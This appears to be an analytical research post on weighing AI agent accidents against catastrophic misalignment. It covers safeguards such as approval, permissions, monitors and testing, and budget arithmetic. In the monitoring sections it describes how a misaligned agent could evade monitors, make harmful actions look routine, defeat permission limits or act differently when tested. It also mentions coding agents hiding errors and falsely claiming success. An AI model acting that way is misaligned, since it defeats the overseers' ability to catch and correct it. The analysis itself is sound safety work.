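BP did track some measures relevant to process safety but did not understand or accept what they showed, according to the US Department of Energy's *Safety Culture Weakness Cited in BP Accident* (2007). Five years after Texas City, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded at BP's Macondo well. US investigators again found that BP and the rig's operator, Transocean, had concentrated on matters such as worker injury rates, according to Insurance Journal (2012).

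These cases show that a falling count of small accidents can reassure people about a risk the count doesn't measure. An AI company could make the same mistake if its agents accidentally deleted fewer databases and it took this as evidence that they had no unintended aims. The cases can't show how common the problem is, because they come from investigations of BP after disasters, not from a random sample of companies.

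### The appeal of a number

People may give more weight to whatever is expressed as a number, even when the number adds no information. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 people. In one, 1,000 people chose between a cheap hotel and a more expensive one with a better rating. When the ratings were numbers and the prices were rows of cash symbols, 51.6% chose the expensive hotel. When the prices were numbers and the ratings were rows of stars, 33.0% did.

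The effect also appeared in hiring tasks with financial incentives and in real charitable donations. Chang and colleagues attribute it partly to how easy numbers are to compare, since the effect was weaker when the numbers were harder to process. People who felt comfortable with numbers were more susceptible, so risk analysts may be too.

None of these experiments involved a safety budget or a rare disaster. In a real company, the figure for accidents may deserve more weight because it rests on better evidence. But "agents cost us $1.2 million last year" could still have an extra advantage over "some experts see a serious risk of catastrophe" just because it gives a number.

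### How unmeasured risks lose out

Performance targets are one likely reason that attention follows what can be measured. A manager who cuts losses from agent accidents by 20% can prove it at the end of the year, but one who halves the yearly probability of a catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1% can't, because a year without a catastrophe was almost certain either way. Elected leaders have a similar problem. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) explains that voters rarely reward spending that prevents a disaster decades away.

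Analysts may also leave a catastrophe out of a total because they don't know its probability, which has the same effect as setting the probability to zero. Phillips-Robins found no public US regulatory assessment that tried to calculate the value of reducing pandemics or regulating misaligned AI. Some government climate models left out extreme outcomes, and the Supreme Court had allowed agencies to round small, uncertain risks down to zero in some circumstances.

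An official estimate can mislead almost as much as having no estimate. According to *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), before the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttle programme eventually lost two of its 135 flights. The engineers' judgement was far closer, although they had no large sample of launches either.

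Courts add to the neglect because they mostly act after someone has been harmed, and no company can pay damages that exceed its assets. Wiener calls the resulting lack of incentive to prevent catastrophes "underdeterrence".

There is little evidence about AI itself. Touzet and colleagues conclude that published attempts to quantify AI risk choose what to quantify based more on available measurements than on clear priorities. They work for an organisation that promotes risk modelling, but their conclusion is plausible because a benchmark score is much easier to produce than an estimate of harm. Their conclusion covers only research, and there appears to be no public audit of how AI companies or regulators divide their safety spending between accidents and catastrophic misalignment.

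### The claim that catastrophe distracts

In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI "doomsday" when AI poses risks today. According to Price's summary, the editorial argued partly that such talk distracts from present risks. It also argued that if the public thinks of AI as an all-powerful machine, investors may put more money into AI companies, and the case for regulating the companies' present conduct may weaken. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee also warned against letting exaggerated fears distract policymakers, though the committee did not rule out catastrophe. The article itself argues that wealthy groups in rich countries can focus on future suffering while ignoring people who suffer now.

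Some psychological research supports the concern. Keller (2016), in *Assessing Risk in the Absence of Quantifiability*, refers to a large literature finding that people overestimate rare but evocative risks and underestimate common ones. Yudkowsky (2008) describes a 1978 study in which people greatly overestimated how often people die of rare causes.

This can be consistent with the research on neglected disasters, though the two seem to conflict. People tend to judge an event's probability by how easily examples come to mind. They may overestimate the probability of plane crashes, which they have seen in the news, and underestimate that of a disaster that has never happened, because they have no examples to recall. They could overestimate or underestimate the probability of catastrophic misalignment, which has never happened but has appeared in many films.

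Price replied to *Nature* that people can care about both kinds of risk, and that a more disastrous outcome deserves attention at a lower probability. Anyone who wants to dismiss a possible extinction therefore needs very strong evidence. This is a good argument for investigating the risk, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on it. A regulator with ten inspectors still has to decide how to divide them between the two problems.

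Present harms can receive more money even as their share of the budget falls. Suppose a government spends $100 million on AI harms, all of it on present ones. Warnings about catastrophe then lead it to raise the total and give 40% to catastrophe. If the total rises to $200 million, present harms receive $120 million. If it rises only to $150 million, they receive $90 million. Whether concern about catastrophe takes money from present harms therefore depends on how much new money the warnings bring in.

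### Experiments with news headlines

The best direct test of distraction so far concerns public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

One group of participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a uniform newspaper style so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. Not every experiment used all three measures.

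Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, their readers also rated AI's capability to cause present harms 0.18 points higher. In the third, participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

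The second experiment did point towards distraction. The existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the larger third experiment, perceived impact rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The published figures for the third experiment imply a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as the second experiment's looks unlikely.

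This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about present harms. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, and weaker still about governments and funders. Survey respondents can rate both kinds of harm highly, but a funder has to choose between them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

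Later work suggests that warnings of catastrophe may not be especially effective at getting the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest. The study tested what motivates the public, so it does not replicate the headline experiments or measure how anyone divides a budget.

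### A mismatch among experts

In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. "Overreliance and unsafe use" came 8th out of 24, but 20th by average severity. This category covers problems close to the everyday ones behind many agent accidents.

Experts may worry more about familiar harms than the severity of those harms warrants. Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations: risks outside an expert's own field may be especially salient, or the severity scale may miss something experts care about. The rankings of severity and concern also come from different groups, since experts rated severity only for risks they knew well but chose their top concerns from the whole list.

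The severity ranking also doesn't order risks by expected loss, because it averages scores from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A risk certain to reach level 3 averages 3, and so does one equally likely to be negligible or catastrophic, although the second has a far higher expected loss. The five risks ranked most severe had averages between 3.44 and 3.49, so small differences can change their order.

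Weapons and cyberattacks, rated among the most severe risks, were also the most common top concern, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, so the experts did not neglect catastrophe in general. Competition between developers or states was rated equally severe but did not make the top five concerns. The mismatch therefore doesn't show a consistent bias in either direction. Measurability may have affected the severity scores themselves, because Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on financial harm if it was easier to quantify than, say, harm to democracy.

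### Reporting both risks fairly

Abrahamsson (2000), in *Treatment of Uncertainty in Risk Based Regulations and Standards for Risk Analysis*, illustrates two kinds of uncertainty with a pair of dice. Someone keeps rolling the first die, so anyone can learn its odds by watching. The second sits under a cover, and people have to judge which side is up. Routine accidents are more like the first die, while the probability of catastrophic misalignment is more like the second. An analyst should say which inputs come from counting and which from judgement, and give a range for each.

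The ranges should be wide. When 11 European teams analysed the risk from the same ammonia storage facility, their estimates varied greatly, even though this was an ordinary industrial plant. Abrahamsson also warns against using only the range on which all experts agree. Experts tend to underestimate their uncertainty, so the most overconfident expert would set the limits.

Suppose that a regulator with good accident records estimates yearly accident losses at $2 billion, and that experts put the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% and its cost at $1 trillion. The next table changes one of these invented figures at a time.

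| Assumption | Type of input | Accident loss | Expected loss from catastrophe | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | Both | $2 billion | $1 billion | Accidents |
| Accidents cost $1.5 billion | Measured | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | Accidents |
| Accidents cost $3 billion | Measured | $3 billion | $1 billion | Accidents |
| Probability is 0.01% | Judged | $2 billion | $0.1 billion | Accidents |
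| Probability is 1% | Judged | $2 billion | $10 billion | Catastrophe |
| Catastrophe costs $100 billion | Judged | $2 billion | $0.1 billion | Accidents |
| Catastrophe costs $10 trillion | Judged | $2 billion | $10 billion | Catastrophe |

Only the inputs estimated by judgment change which risk ranks higher, so better accident records would not settle the comparison. They could still help the regulator reduce accidents.

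Officials have to decide how to guard against catastrophes, and Phillips-Robins argues that their choices imply a view of the odds even if they state none. For example, suppose a safeguard costs $500 million a year and would halve the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Rejecting it on cost alone makes sense only if the yearly probability of the catastrophe is below 0.1%. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, think such numbers mislead and that we can only tell stories about these events. Phillips-Robins recommends publishing the numbers together with written reasons, which is better than leaving the probability blank, provided that readers can see how much of the estimate is judgement.

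Abrahamsson summarises the six levels of detail that the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell described for reporting uncertainty. These levels apply to the regulator's catastrophe estimate as follows.

| Level | What the analyst reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard, without numbers | Agents could escape human control |
| 1 | The worst case, without a probability | Everyone dies |
| 2 | A plausible upper limit | A loss of $10 trillion |
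| 3 | A best estimate | An expected loss of $1 billion a year |
| 4 | One probability distribution | The yearly chance of exceeding each size of loss |
| 5 | A separate distribution for each competing view | One curve for sceptics and another for worried experts |

Level 0 can be enough when a remedy is cheap and obviously useful, such as keeping backups in a separate place. A comparison between two risks should use the same level for both. Anyone who compares the average cost of accidents (level 3) with human extinction (level 1) will find catastrophe more important whatever its probability. Comparing a dollar figure for accidents with an unquantified hazard (level 0) creates the opposite bias, because a total can include only the accidents.

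*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that research on catastrophic AI risk usually leaves uncertainty implicit, in narratives or sets of scenarios. It describes one method that instead places each risk in a band and records the assumptions behind that placement. Bands avoid false precision, but a single band can still hide disagreement between experts.

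Suppose half the regulator's experts put the yearly probability at 0.01% and half at 1%. At level 4, the analyst averages their estimates to get about 0.5% and an expected loss of about $5 billion, more than twice the loss from accidents. At level 5, the regulator also sees the expected loss for each group, $100 million for the first and $10 billion for the second. The average is still useful for setting a budget, but with the separate figures the regulator can see that which risk looks larger depends on which group it believes.

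## Which safeguards reduce both risks

A monitor that catches 90% of accidental errors in tests, such as deleting the wrong folder, should catch about 90% of them in use, because an agent making a mistake isn't trying to evade the monitor. A capable misaligned agent may choose its actions with the monitor in mind, so the average catch rate can be misleading.

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions in ordinary conditions but only half in an unusual condition that makes up 1% of cases. It would miss about 1.5% of accidents if they occurred at random, but nearly half of a misaligned agent's harmful actions if those fell mainly in the unusual condition.

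Combining safeguards may help less against misalignment than against accidents. Three safeguards that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only one in 1,000 if they fail independently. Their failures may be roughly independent in accidents, but a misaligned agent that takes all three into account can make them fail together.

The best argument that one safeguard can reduce both risks is that blocking a dangerous action prevents the harm, whatever led the agent to attempt it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four possible reasons: the agent oversteps while trying to help, makes an honest mistake, is hijacked by an attacker's hidden instructions, or pursues a goal of its own. But Anthropic tuned its own monitor on overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, and it says it doesn't currently see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. We therefore can't tell from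 the monitor's success against accidents how well it would work against misalignment.

### Approval and permissions

An approval step requires the agent to ask a person before it acts. It matters most for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database. In the cases that Halamish and Tokarev collected, almost all the deletions involved a coding agent that needed no confirmation for destructive commands. They estimate that an approval step would cover most of those deletions. Nobody has tested that estimate, and they work for a company that sells security products, but an approval step is still an obvious safeguard to add.

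People review an AI agent's requests badly when there are too many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

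Users might review approval requests more carefully if the agent made fewer of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Anthropic's earlier study classed about 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible, so an agent that asked only about those would make about one request per 125 actions.

Only part of the protection that human approval gives against accidents should extend to misalignment. A person judges an action by its description, and a misaligned agent might have reason to make a harmful action look routine. Descriptions can be unclear even without such a motive, as in 31 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, where the request didn't make clear what the command would do. Approval is a stronger safeguard if separate software works out what the action would change and shows that to the person.

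Narrow permissions limit which files, accounts and systems an agent can reach. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) points out that the PocketOS agent had credentials that let it delete the live database. Without those credentials, the same bad guess would have produced an error message. Zhong and colleagues found that 42% of the harmful cases affected files outside the project the agent was working on, which suggests that narrower access would have prevented many of them.

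Software has to enforce these limits. In five of Yan's 30 cases, a person relied on a written instruction as if the agent had to follow it. Enforcement can still fail. One developer loaded 14 rules against dangerous commands and confirmed that they were active, but the tool didn't apply them and the agent twice deleted a branch of code. People also switch off limits that are too strict. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who disabled deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

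Of the safeguards here, narrow permissions probably carry over best from accidents to misalignment, because an agent can't use access it doesn't have, whatever its aim. This protection depends on the software that enforces it, and the 2026 escapes from test environments show that capable models can sometimes get past such limits.

### Backups, spending limits and logs

Backups reduce the harm from an error that has already happened. At PocketOS, the agent could also access the newer backups. IANS recommends backups that nobody can alter, stored where agents' credentials don't work.

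Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can't accept its own changes. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without the system.

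Backups that the agent can't reach should make it possible to restore damaged files, whether a mistake or a misaligned aim caused the damage. They can't undo a password leak or deaths in a catastrophe.

Spending and rate limits stop an agent that repeats an expensive action. The accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill paid about $3.33 per call, so a limit of 100 calls an hour would have kept the bill to about $333. The oversized database needed a monthly budget instead, because its $375 monthly charge built up too slowly for a rate limit to matter. Limits also need testing. In one of Yan's cases, a scheduled task that should have stopped after 17 runs ran 116 times, by the user's own count.

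Against misalignment, these limits mainly help by slowing down any plan that needs a lot of computing or money. A sudden stop may also alert someone. But a single action that uses little of either can do enormous harm, so a low budget is weak protection if the agent has access to important systems.

Action logs record what an agent did, when, and on whose behalf. They can shorten the time an error stays hidden, though they don't prevent it. Halamish and Tokarev think missing logs are the main reason damage to data goes unnoticed. Logs also help with repairs, since people in Yan's cases often had to decide which of several conflicting records was correct before they could resume work.

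Logs are more useful for studying misalignment than for stopping it. They can help investigators tell whether an agent acted on a mistaken belief or broke a rule. They help against a misaligned agent only if the agent cannot edit them and someone reads them before the harm is complete.

### Monitoring

A monitor checks each action before it takes effect and blocks the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic's monitor is another AI model that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision.

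In the experiment with paid testers, the monitor blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). People caught only six of the 116 it missed (about 5%), well below their overall rate of 13.6%. Adding human review to the monitor would have raised the total caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so two safeguards together can catch much less than the sum of their separate rates.

Real errors were harder to catch. In a separate Anthropic test, the monitor missed 17% of 52 overeager agent actions from its employees' sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. The monitor mistakenly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

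Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and Anthropic sells the product.

The best evidence on misalignment comes from deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested a monitor by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. It also caught about half of the previously missed attacks that Apollo had kept secret, so Anthropic had not simply tuned it to known examples.

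Those attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects its model to do unprompted, so they represent misalignment better than ordinary accidents do. But a future agent may be more capable than the people who designed the attacks. The monitor and the agent also come from the same company, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes. The benefits of monitoring should partly carry over to misalignment, and developers need to measure how much they do for each new model.

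### Training and testing

Developers can train a model to follow instructions more consistently, check its assumptions and stop when it can't finish a task safely. Al Hasan and Biswas found that coding agents often changed their environment, suppressed errors or made unsupported claims of success when they should have stopped. Tang and colleagues measured a decline in problems per message, which suggests that newer models do better, although improved tools and more experienced users could also explain it.

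How much reliability training reduces the risk from misalignment depends on what the training changes. An agent that has learned to stop and report failure honestly should be less likely to cause either routine accidents or a catastrophe. But the training can also make an agent better at completing whatever it attempts, which would make a misaligned agent more dangerous.

Testing before release can find common failures. In Wang and colleagues' simulations of real accidents, current models repeated the harm often enough that a few dozen runs would reveal the problem. Testing is weaker evidence about misalignment. A bad result proves that the model can behave that way, but a good result is harder to interpret because a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently.

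| Safeguard | Protection against accidents | Carry-over to misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Good for rare, clear requests; poor for frequent ones | Partial: the person may not see the real effect |
| Narrow permissions | Strong if software enforces them | Strong, unless the agent defeats the enforcement |
| Backups | Strong for lost data, if stored separately | Strong for data, none for most catastrophic harm |
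| Spending and rate limits | Strong for runaway costs | Weak to partial: they slow some harm |
| Action logs | Help people find and repair errors | Partial: useful if protected and read in time |
| Monitoring | Caught 83% to 89% of dangerous actions in Anthropic's tests | Partial: attacks by testers are the best evidence |
| Training for reliability | Probably helps, but hard to separate from other changes | Uncertain: it may improve skill without improving aims |
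| Testing before release | Good for common failures | Partial: bad results are more informative than good ones |

### Accidents as warnings

If small accidents and catastrophes had the same causes, preventing the accidents would also prevent the catastrophes. The American safety writer H. W. Heinrich made this idea famous in 1931. He estimated that of every 330 workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. People usually conclude that a company can prevent major injuries by reducing minor ones.

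The evidence for the ratio is weak. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, reports that nobody has been able to find the original data. Heinrich also changed the description of the 330 accidents between editions without explanation, and counted almost any injury that needed more than first aid as "major". The ratio also can't hold for every hazard, since someone who falls ten floors through an open hole doesn't have a 10 in 11 chance of escaping injury.

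Even a correct ratio wouldn't show that the two kinds of injury decline together. Manuele cites US insurance data in which claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much between 1999 and 2003 as claims below $2,000. Efforts to reduce small injuries may also have reduced large ones, but by a much smaller proportion.

Krause (2010) reports in *New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities* that about 80% of the less serious injuries at six large companies had little potential to be serious. Krause recommends tracking the rest, which come from situations that could have killed someone. Suppose a company has 1,000 minor injuries a year, of which 200 came from such situations. It could prevent 300 of the other 800, report a 30% improvement and leave the risk of death unchanged. A safety consultancy conducted the study and its clients paid for it, so the 80% figure needs independent support.

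Two larger studies seem to disagree about whether minor injuries predict deaths. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 years of data and found no discernible association between the rate of recordable injuries and deaths. Chance is part of the reason, because a firm with one injury in 200,000 hours of work could have a true rate anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66 injuries per 200,000 hours. The study reports more than 3 trillion hours of internal company records, which would take about 90 million people working full time for all 17 years, so that total is probably wrong or includes much more than the construction companies involved.

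Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, found more support for Heinrich in records from 27,466 US mines. They used each year's injuries to predict whether a mine would have a death the following year. Mines that had lost more than 100 working days to injury were 17 times as likely to have a death as mines that had lost none. But large mines have more of every kind of accident, and when the researchers adjusted for hours worked, the ratio fell to 2.7.

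With the same adjustment, each additional injury that caused lost days or needed only medical treatment raised the probability of a death by about 1%, an effect that could easily be due to chance. Each permanently disabling injury raised it by 37%, and each reportable near miss by 2%. The two studies therefore agree more than they seem to, because ordinary minor injuries predict little in either.

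The causes help explain this. Handling materials caused about a third of the mines' less serious injuries but wasn't among the ten leading causes of death. Roof falls caused 73% of the reported near misses and 9% of deaths. A roof fall that injures no one is a better warning of deaths than a cut finger.

For agents, the equivalent warning is behaviour that could be part of a larger failure, regardless of how much harm it causes. An agent that deletes a month's work because it misread a file name does serious damage but provides little evidence about misalignment. An agent that uses credentials without permission, hides an error or continues after an order to stop provides more evidence, even if it does no damage. Al Hasan and Biswas found that broken constraints, bypassed authorisation and deception were among the main risks in coding-agent failures, so there may be many such warnings to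 study.

Some remedies reduce the loss from an accident without correcting the behavior that caused it. Separate backups would have made the PocketOS deletion much less damaging, but the agent would still have broken a rule. Before the Texas City explosion, BP's corrective actions similarly addressed only immediate or superficial causes, according to the Department of Energy. For each agent accident, a company should therefore record both what would have limited the loss and why the agent acted as it did.

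### When fewer accidents bring more danger

People give agents more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. The share passes 40% by about the 750th session, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*.

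This can be reasonable. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be replacing routine approval with closer attention to unusual events. But Yan cites automation research that found long periods of reliable operation make people worse at monitoring.

More trust can cancel out the benefit of fewer errors. Suppose a company's agents cause 100 accidents a year at an average of $5,000, for a total of $500,000. Better safeguards halve the number of accidents, so the company trusts its agents with access to live systems, and the average cost rises to $15,000. The remaining 50 accidents now cost $750,000 a year. The wider access would also let a misaligned agent do more harm.

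This is a reason to decide on each new permission separately, not to tolerate accidents. A year without deleted files is good evidence that an agent can manage files, but weak evidence that it should control payments.

Developers can also mistake general progress for progress on safety, or present it that way. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) called this "safetywashing". They used standard tests to give each of dozens of models a single capability score, then measured how closely results on each safety benchmark followed that score. Many followed it closely, including a well-known test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore improve its safety scores on these benchmarks by building a more capable model. Some benchmarks showed little connection to capability, and on tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

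The objection has limited force for accidents. If a more capable agent deletes fewer databases because it understands commands better, the reduction in harm is real. But the objection is serious for misalignment, because the same understanding could make an agent better at pursuing an unintended aim.

Later evidence suggests that either capability or safety can improve without the other. Trout and colleagues report steady gains on benchmarks of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, but find that reliability is improving more slowly than capability. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Both are among the most capable models available, so something other than general capability must explain much of the difference.

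A fairer measure would compare a model's safety score with the score expected for its capability. If equally capable models average 80 on a safety benchmark and this one scores 82, only two points could reflect safety work, even if its predecessor scored 70.

### Dividing the money

A safety budget should follow the reduction in harm that each dollar buys, not the size of each risk. For any safeguard:

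return per dollar = (fall in yearly accident loss + fall in yearly probability of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe) ÷ yearly cost

Cutting annual accident losses of $1 billion by 20% saves $200 million a year. Cutting the yearly probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, say from 0.10% to 0.09%, saves $1 billion a year in expectation. If the two programmes cost the same, the second saves five times as much per dollar, provided there is evidence that it achieves that cut. If the second programme cut the probability by only 0.002 percentage points, the expected savings would be equal.

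Extra money is not always best spent on the larger risk. At a yearly probability of 0.1%, the catastrophe has an expected loss of $10 billion, ten times the accident loss. But if the only available programme would lower that probability to 0.0999%, it would reduce the expected loss by $10 million a year, and the accident programme would be 20 times as effective.

Returns also tend to fall as spending rises, because people usually start with the most effective measures. The table shows hypothetical savings from each additional $50 million spent.

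| Spending | Saving from accident prevention | Expected saving from catastrophe prevention |
|---|---|---|
| First $50 million | $200 million | $300 million |
| Second $50 million | $90 million | $150 million |
| Third $50 million | $40 million | $60 million |
| Fourth $50 million | $15 million | $20 million |

The best way to spend $200 million is to put $100 million toward each risk, which saves $740 million. Spending it all on the larger risk would save $530 million. Half the money should therefore go to accidents, even though catastrophe prevention has the higher return in every row.

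The formula adds together a safeguard's benefits for both risks. Suppose stricter permissions would cost $100 million a year, prevent $80 million in accident losses and cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.0005 percentage points, a reduction worth $50 million. A team responsible for only one of the risks would reject them, but the combined benefits exceed the cost by $30 million.

The fall in probability is the hardest input to estimate. Nobody could confirm from experience that the annual probability had fallen from 0.10% to 0.09%, since even over 1,000 years the average number of catastrophes would fall only from 1 to 0.9. The analyst should therefore multiply the claimed saving by the chance that the safeguard works. If that chance is 10%, the $1 billion saving becomes $100 million, and the accident programme is better.

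Doubt of this kind also makes research valuable. Suppose the company can afford only one of the two programmes, and a test could settle beforehand whether the catastrophe safeguard works. There is a 10% chance that it does, in which case the company would choose it and save $1 billion. Otherwise it would choose the accident programme and save $200 million. The expected saving is $280 million with the test and $200 million without it, so the test is worth up to $80 million. No real test would be that conclusive. Apollo's attacks, for example, can measure how often a monitor stops deliberate harm, but not how much that lowers the probability of a catastrophe.
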